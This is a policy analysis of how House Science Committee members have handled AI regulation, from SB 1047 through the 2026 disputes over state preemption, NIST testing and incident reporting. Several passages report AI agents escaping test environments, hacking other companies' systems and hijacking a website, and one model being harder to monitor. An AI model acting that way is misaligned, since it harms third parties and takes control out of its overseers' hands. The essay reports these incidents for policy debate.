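Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, which was close to what she wanted at the federal level, but asked the legislature to put the bill aside. Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), disputing almost every point.

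Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She said developers had no standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm, yet the bill tied their liability to guidance that did not exist. Wiener replied that NIST had just published a detailed draft, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House and an international meeting in Seoul that they would test for such dangers. He said the bill could develop with the science because it referred to standards that others would keep updating, and that legislators who waited for complete clarity would never pass anything. Lofgren had a point about liability, since a company cannot know whether it has met an unfinished standard. But if companies could promise these tests, the science was mature enough for a law to require them.

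She also thought the bill was aimed at the wrong dangers, writing that it dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes and lost jobs. Wiener replied that the bill covered weapons and major cyberattacks, not existential risk, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had named chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities as a possible threat from their own models. He added that California's legislature normally takes up one problem per bill, and listed nine bills then before it on deepfakes, discrimination, labelling and related subjects. He answered the charge of neglect well but did not settle how likely the catastrophes were, and Lofgren was right that direct evidence of them was thin in 2024.

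Their disagreement over open models, which anyone can download and modify, was partly about what the bill said. Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing such models if the law held them responsible for how others used them. She added that a required "kill switch" would deter entrepreneurs, who would not build a product on a model its developer could turn off. Wiener pointed out that developers no longer had to be able to shut a model down once it left their possession. This answered her objection to the switch for downloaded models, but he did not directly address liability for misuse in his letter.

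Lastly, Lofgren worried that companies would leave California or withhold models from it, as Meta had recently withheld one from Europe. Wiener said people had wrongly predicted that companies would leave over the state's privacy law. The bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to follow the rules unless it gave up the whole California market.

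On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They admitted this was "somewhat unusual", Government Technology reported. The state assembly then amended the bill. In a 19 August letter to the assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the changes, especially a new requirement that developers report publicly, but still opposed the bill. They argued that the federal government could better prevent AI-assisted weapons by controlling the physical materials and equipment needed to make them. They also argued that a California law could not keep out an open model released in another state, because people in California could download it.

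They also wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against preemption, but that the federal interest in some subjects, including that of SB 1047, was so large that states "should defer to the federal legislative efforts".

The state senate nevertheless passed the final bill by 29 votes to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Lofgren praised the veto and said the issue "should be handled at the federal level" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

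### Her defence of the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold billions of dollars of the states' broadband funding. Lofgren said the same day that the order "is not lawful". She called on the president to work with both parties in Congress on a federal standard if contradictory state laws really worried him (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan*, 2025).

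She went further in January 2026, telling Kratsios that the order was unconstitutional because it let the administration decide which state laws were too burdensome and where Congress's money should go. She recalled Justice Louis Brandeis's description of the states as laboratories of democracy, and said that without a federal framework "we should be encouraging states to experiment". She also cited Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and a letter from 36 state attorneys general of both parties against hasty preemption.

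This is largely compatible with her stand on SB 1047. In 2024 she asked California's politicians to reject one bill, and they were free to ignore her, as the legislature did, whereas the president was using lawsuits and money to discourage states from legislating at all. Lofgren can think a law unwise and still defend the state's power to pass it. She said in January that she was "not here to defend every state AI law", that some of California's laws were appropriate, and that some bills had deserved their vetoes. She has also consistently preferred a federal standard, provided that Congress writes it.

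Her two positions are less consistent on what states should do while Congress fails to act. She told California to defer in August 2024, when there was no federal framework, but wanted states to experiment in January 2026, when there was still none. Wiener had made much the same argument to her in 2024, saying that Congress had passed almost no major technology law in decades, so California had a duty to protect its people.

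Later events may explain the change. After the veto in 2024, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", but by January 2026 Congress had not passed a framework and a new administration was trying to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. That is a good reason to want more from the states, but it also means that Wiener had judged Congress more accurately than Lofgren had.

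She could also separate the two cases by subject, leaving states to regulate what AI does to their residents and the federal government to regulate how companies build the largest models. In the transcript of the January hearing she said that the vetoed legislation went "beyond the scope of what a state should do", which suggests a distinction of this kind. It would allow state laws on deepfakes and chatbots but exclude SB 1047. SB 53 is harder to classify. This narrower law by Wiener makes the largest developers publish information about safety. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the earlier veto, and Matsui (2025), another California Democrat, referred to it in a letter opposing preemption. Lofgren did not name it in January. She had welcomed the public reporting added to SB 1047, so she may well consider SB 53 appropriate, even though it concerns the same models.

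### The Republican answer

At the January hearing, Kratsios defended the president's order by saying that a "patchwork" of state laws favours the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers to comply with all of them. Lofgren and Eshoo made a related point in 2024, when they warned that SB 1047 could entrench the big AI developers. The argument is strongest against laws that apply to every company, and weaker against one like SB 1047, which exempted anyone who had not spent $100 million on a model.

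Babin did not discuss state laws in his opening statement that day. Obernolte, who chaired the hearing, called for a federal framework. The two were more cautious in their 18 February letter to the Government Accountability Office (House Science Committee Republicans, 2026). They asked for a review of laws written for AI and older laws that could apply to it, but did not ask for preemption or single out any state. They sent Lofgren a copy and supported the request by quoting the House's bipartisan AI task force, which had recommended a study of existing laws and "preemptive provisions" in December 2024.

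In the committee's announcement, its Republicans described the growing number of rules as "an increasingly complex framework for AI innovation". The review could show how accurate that is by counting the state laws that conflict and those that merely repeat one another or cover different harms. Congress would need to know this before deciding what to override. The president had issued his order two months before the chairmen asked for the information.

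In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still apply their general laws to AI and regulate models after release, FedScoop reported.

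The draft therefore divides the work between Washington and the states much as Lofgren seemed to want in 2024. It also treats the kind of danger she then called hypothetical as serious. But House Democrats' commission on AI, of which she is an ex officio co-chair, rejected the draft on the day it came out, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The trade union federation AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed its preemption of state laws. The commission's statement may not reflect Lofgren's own view of a three-year ban, because Ted Lieu, who helps lead the commission, said it spoke only for itself.

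Republicans did not unite behind the draft either. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill. In September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel saw no quick route to a law. Lieu had said in June that the commission would give Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year, ready for a Democratic majority.

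## Where the parties agree and part on AI safety

The committee's leaders have agreed more about AI safety than about research budgets or state laws. Lucas and Lofgren jointly criticised AI safety research in 2023, and since 2024 both parties on the committee have supported a centre at NIST to test advanced AI. The clearest difference came in autumn 2026, over what companies should disclose when they lose control of their AI systems.

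### Is AI safety research good enough to guide policy?

NIST set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) after President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The institute was to write technical guidance on the risks of AI and pay outside groups for research. On 14 December, Lucas and Lofgren wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about that research. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Mike Collins and Democrats Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee, all subcommittee leaders, also signed the letter.

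The six members praised NIST's work on trustworthy AI but doubted that the field it was about to fund was ready. They wrote that findings were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). Good tests of whether successive language models could be trusted might take years to develop. They also accused outside groups of routinely hiding "behind secrecy" and failing to give evidence for their claims. One footnote cited a report on AI and biosecurity by RAND, a policy research institute, as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

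The members asked NIST to hold safety research to the same scientific standards as other federally funded work and to brief them on how it would award the money. They did not conclude that the risks were small. Poor research can understate a danger as easily as exaggerate it, so that conclusion would not have followed.

Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, said NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that the agency planned to fund two outside groups, without any apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session about the institute on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico report, identified one of the groups as RAND, citing an AI researcher and a policy professional at a technology company. Vaughan would not confirm or deny this, and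 Lofgren's office declined to comment.

RAND was a contentious choice because its senior staff had advised extensively on the executive order that led to the institute. It had also received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of causes linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. Critics said the movement paid too much attention to possible AI catastrophes. The evidence for the RAND connection comes from two unnamed people. The complaint about process is stronger because Lucas's office made it on the record and it would apply to any recipient.

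NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. It would not say whether its staff had named RAND on 2 November. On 19 December it publicly asked experts and companies for advice on testing AI models. WIRED, in a report republished by AIPressRoom, could not establish whether the request was a response to the letter.

The charge that the field lacked evidence is weaker now than in 2023, when legislators had far fewer reliable reports of what AI systems had done. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies' systems, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). An event in which a system acts outside the limits its developer set, with effects the developer did not intend, is called a loss-of-control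 incident. In September a Senate subcommittee heard testimony about such incidents from Chris Painter, the president of METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed the need for reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems".

The incidents do not settle every claim the six members doubted. An agent that breaks into a company's servers shows that developers can lose control of a model, but it gives little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the kind of danger RAND had studied.

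The doubts about definitions and measurement have held up better. In June 2026 the committee approved a bill that would have NIST develop common definitions for AI flaws and incidents, which suggests that researchers had not agreed on them. Measurement may also be getting harder. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was much harder to monitor than the company's earlier models. NIST could spend years perfecting a test that no longer suits the models companies are selling by the time it is ready.

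Secrecy also remains a problem, although the best recent example concerns a company. Irwin cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Much of the information about such incidents comes from companies, journalists and testimony, and little of it has had the peer review the letter asked for. But peer review is slow, so legislators who waited for it would usually be judging models that had already been replaced.

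### Should the government test advanced AI?

Despite doubts about the research, the committee wanted the government to do some of it. In September 2024 it approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, sponsored by Obernolte, one of the letter's signatories. The bill would have given NIST a permanent centre to study and evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems. This is consistent with the letter, because a measurement agency could be useful in a field with poor tests. That summer, Lofgren had objected that California's SB 1047 would make companies rely on safety tests that nobody had yet developed.

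The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The next month, Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that members had made "lofty promises" on AI but failed to pass any large package. By then, employees at AISI were expecting to lose their jobs. Congress had not established the institute in law, so the new administration could have closed it without congressional approval.

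The AI Safety Institute survived, with a different emphasis. In May 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House's select committee on China urged the Commerce Department to give it a larger role, citing a "strong national security need" to understand and predict China's progress in AI (House China Committee (2025)). In June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Government Executive (2026) reported that the administration planned to use the centre to run security analyses of leading models, and Kratsios said it had "a very important role" to play.

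The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which was before the committee on 25 June 2026, would again rename the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, this time to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. Obernolte and Foushee, who had both signed the 2023 letter, introduced the bill with Babin.

The centre would evaluate AI's risks to national and economic security, work with companies that chose to cooperate, and support voluntary standards. According to House Science Committee Republicans, the bill would bar it from regulating and from making or enforcing rules. A company could therefore refuse to let the centre test a model, or release one that had done badly in its tests. The centre's findings could still influence customers and other agencies, as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does.

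Babin and Lofgren supported the centre for somewhat different reasons. At the markup, Babin presented it as a way to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, called it a bipartisan initiative "to measure risks of advanced AI systems" and to share information about them. One centre can do both jobs, but a small staff would have to choose which to do first, since evaluating a Chinese model for hidden security flaws would not show whether an American company can control its own agents.

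The main open question was how much money the bill should authorize for the centre. Members had prepared amendments to raise the amount. Babin said he fully supported them and that the funding should "perhaps be higher" than they proposed. But he also said the committee should not choose a figure that would hurt the bill's chances later, and he promised to work with its sponsors on the number (House Science Committee Republicans). His openness to a higher figure was unusual, because he has complained that Washington judges success by its spending.

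### The ten bills of June 2026

The committee approved nine other AI bills that day. Eight of the ten had lead sponsors from both parties in Lofgren's account of them.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte (R), Foushee (D), Babin (R) | Authorize the testing centre at NIST |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | Ross (D), Hurd (R) | Set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws to NIST |
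| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | Obernolte (R), after Eshoo (D) in the last Congress | Give researchers and small businesses shared computing power and data |
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act (H.R. 9341) | Babin (R), Lofgren (D) | Help agencies prepare their data for training AI |
| READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) | McBride (D), Obernolte (R) | Develop standard templates for documenting models |
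| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893) | Foushee (D), Moylan (R) | Support ways to detect and label AI-generated content |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) | Lofgren (D), Lucas (R) | Fund fellowships and training in trustworthy AI |
| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) | Fong (R), Salinas (D) | Fund AI scholarships and research on AI education |
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) | Kean (R), Amo (D) | Pay for AI teaching materials and teacher training in schools |
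| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act (H.R. 9372) | Subramanyam (D) | Develop ways to measure data centres' energy and water use |

According to summaries by the committee's Republicans, none of these bills would require an AI company to do anything. That made agreement easier and kept the bills within the committee's jurisdiction.

Lofgren was pleased with the package but not with how the committee had reached it. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026), she said the process had "strayed from the usual good faith efforts". She said Republicans had voted down some Democratic priorities and kept others from being considered, with the threat that a bill might otherwise be thrown out. Her examples were data centres, the role of community colleges and young people's exposure to AI.

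The record supports part of her complaint. The vote list in House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* shows that the committee defeated two Democratic amendments, both to the NSF education bill, and that Democrats withdrew seven others. One of the seven, by Lofgren, would have added her disclosure pilot to the bill on AI-generated content. But Obernolte also withdrew two amendments, and the committee adopted many Democratic ones by voice vote. The list does not show which amendments Republicans barred beforehand or why members withdrew theirs.

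Babin's statement after the markup thanked colleagues for their work but did not respond to the complaint. He had said beforehand that he would welcome "constructive amendments". Republicans may have had a procedural reason for refusing some of the amendments. Rules on children's use of chatbots, for instance, would probably involve the Energy and Commerce Committee, and a bill that needs a second committee's approval could stall there. That would not explain the objection to community colleges, which are well within the Science Committee's usual business.

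The committee reported all ten bills favourably to the House, which makes them ready for a floor vote, but none appears to have received one by early December. Lofgren said in June that she hoped the House would take them up before the Congress ended. Any that have not become law by then will lapse.

### Should companies have to report failures?

On 15 September 2026 the committee's members met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts AI models and was one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had hacked. The meeting was open to members of both parties. Babin and Lofgren each published a statement the same day.

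Babin's office called the subject an "AI agent cyber incident". He thanked the companies for a productive discussion and said the country could promote trustworthy systems "without sacrificing the innovation that gives America a competitive edge". He said AI had risks and opportunities "like any new technology", and that the main goal was still for the United States, not the Chinese Communist Party, to lead the race (House Science Committee Republicans). He promised to keep talking to AI companies, but announced no bill, hearing or request for documents.

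Lofgren said she was "concerned about recent loss-of-control incidents", and her office reported that members had discussed how to prevent more of them and what policies an AI governance strategy might need. Describing such an event as a cyber incident suggests that weak defences were the problem, which better security at the hacked companies might solve. Describing it as a loss of control places the problem with the developer, whose agents did something it had not intended. Both descriptions are accurate, but only Lofgren's leads naturally to asking developers to account for what happened.

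The committee had already approved one proposal in June, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. NIST would collect voluntary reports of AI failures, vulnerabilities and security incidents, in consultation with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Lofgren compared it with the National Vulnerability Database, in which NIST lists known weaknesses in software.

The comparison is a little generous, because outside researchers find many software flaws by examining products that anyone can buy, so the database of those flaws does not depend wholly on what companies admit. When an agent escapes during a company's private test, outsiders may never learn of it unless the agent damages something of theirs. Babin noted in his statement that Hugging Face had been first to disclose the July incidents, and the silence over the German website suggests that developers will not always volunteer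 such information. Voluntary reports would help NIST understand how AI systems fail, but they would be a poor guide to how often that happens.

On 28 October, Lofgren and the other Democratic leaders of the House committees that deal with AI wrote to five leading AI companies. They requested information and asked the companies to report safety incidents and misalignment (cases where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) to Congress within 48 hours on a continuing basis. House Science Committee Democrats' *Press Releases* (2026) quoted them as saying there was "no question now that Congress must act", but that it needed the best information first.

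| | Flaw reporting bill (H.R. 9333) | Democrats' letter of 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NIST | Congress |
| Deadline | None set in the committee's summary | 48 hours |
| Duty to report | None | None |
| Support on the committee | Both parties | Democrats |

The members who sent the letter were in the minority and could not subpoena the companies, so the companies did not have to answer. None of the five appears to have replied publicly. After similar letters in August, The Next Web summed up the position as "No hearing. No subpoena. No rule." Earlier in October, Lofgren had also complained that the Commerce Department had not produced a single document in response to her oversight requests.

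Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee that heard Painter, invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify at the same hearing, but Altman declined, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Hawley also asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause, an idea that goes well beyond anything Babin has proposed.

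Several other Republicans have supported mandatory rules. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan and others. It would require companies to report critical safety incidents to a new undersecretary of commerce for AI security, who would also oversee rulemaking, CFO Dive reported. This is compatible with Obernolte's bill for the NIST centre, because the centre would test models without regulating anyone and the undersecretary would handle regulation.

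A separate bill introduced by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). Moran and the Democratic committee leaders thus disagree mainly about the deadline and who should be told first. A report after two days might help other companies defend themselves against an agent that was still active, but a report after a week would probably be more accurate.

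OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements, and Rozen reported that Senator Ted Cruz was among the smaller number of Republicans who joined Democrats in asking for new rules. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and sets civil penalties for those that do not. Babin has not publicly taken a side on mandatory reporting, so he may be less opposed to it than his silence in September suggests.

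Democrats will have more power once they control the House in January. As chair, Lofgren could seek subpoenas for records of past incidents. House Democrats were also preparing a select committee on AI with its own subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But a subpoena can only get particular documents or testimony. Congress would have to pass a law to make every developer report each new incident within 48 hours, which would require either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
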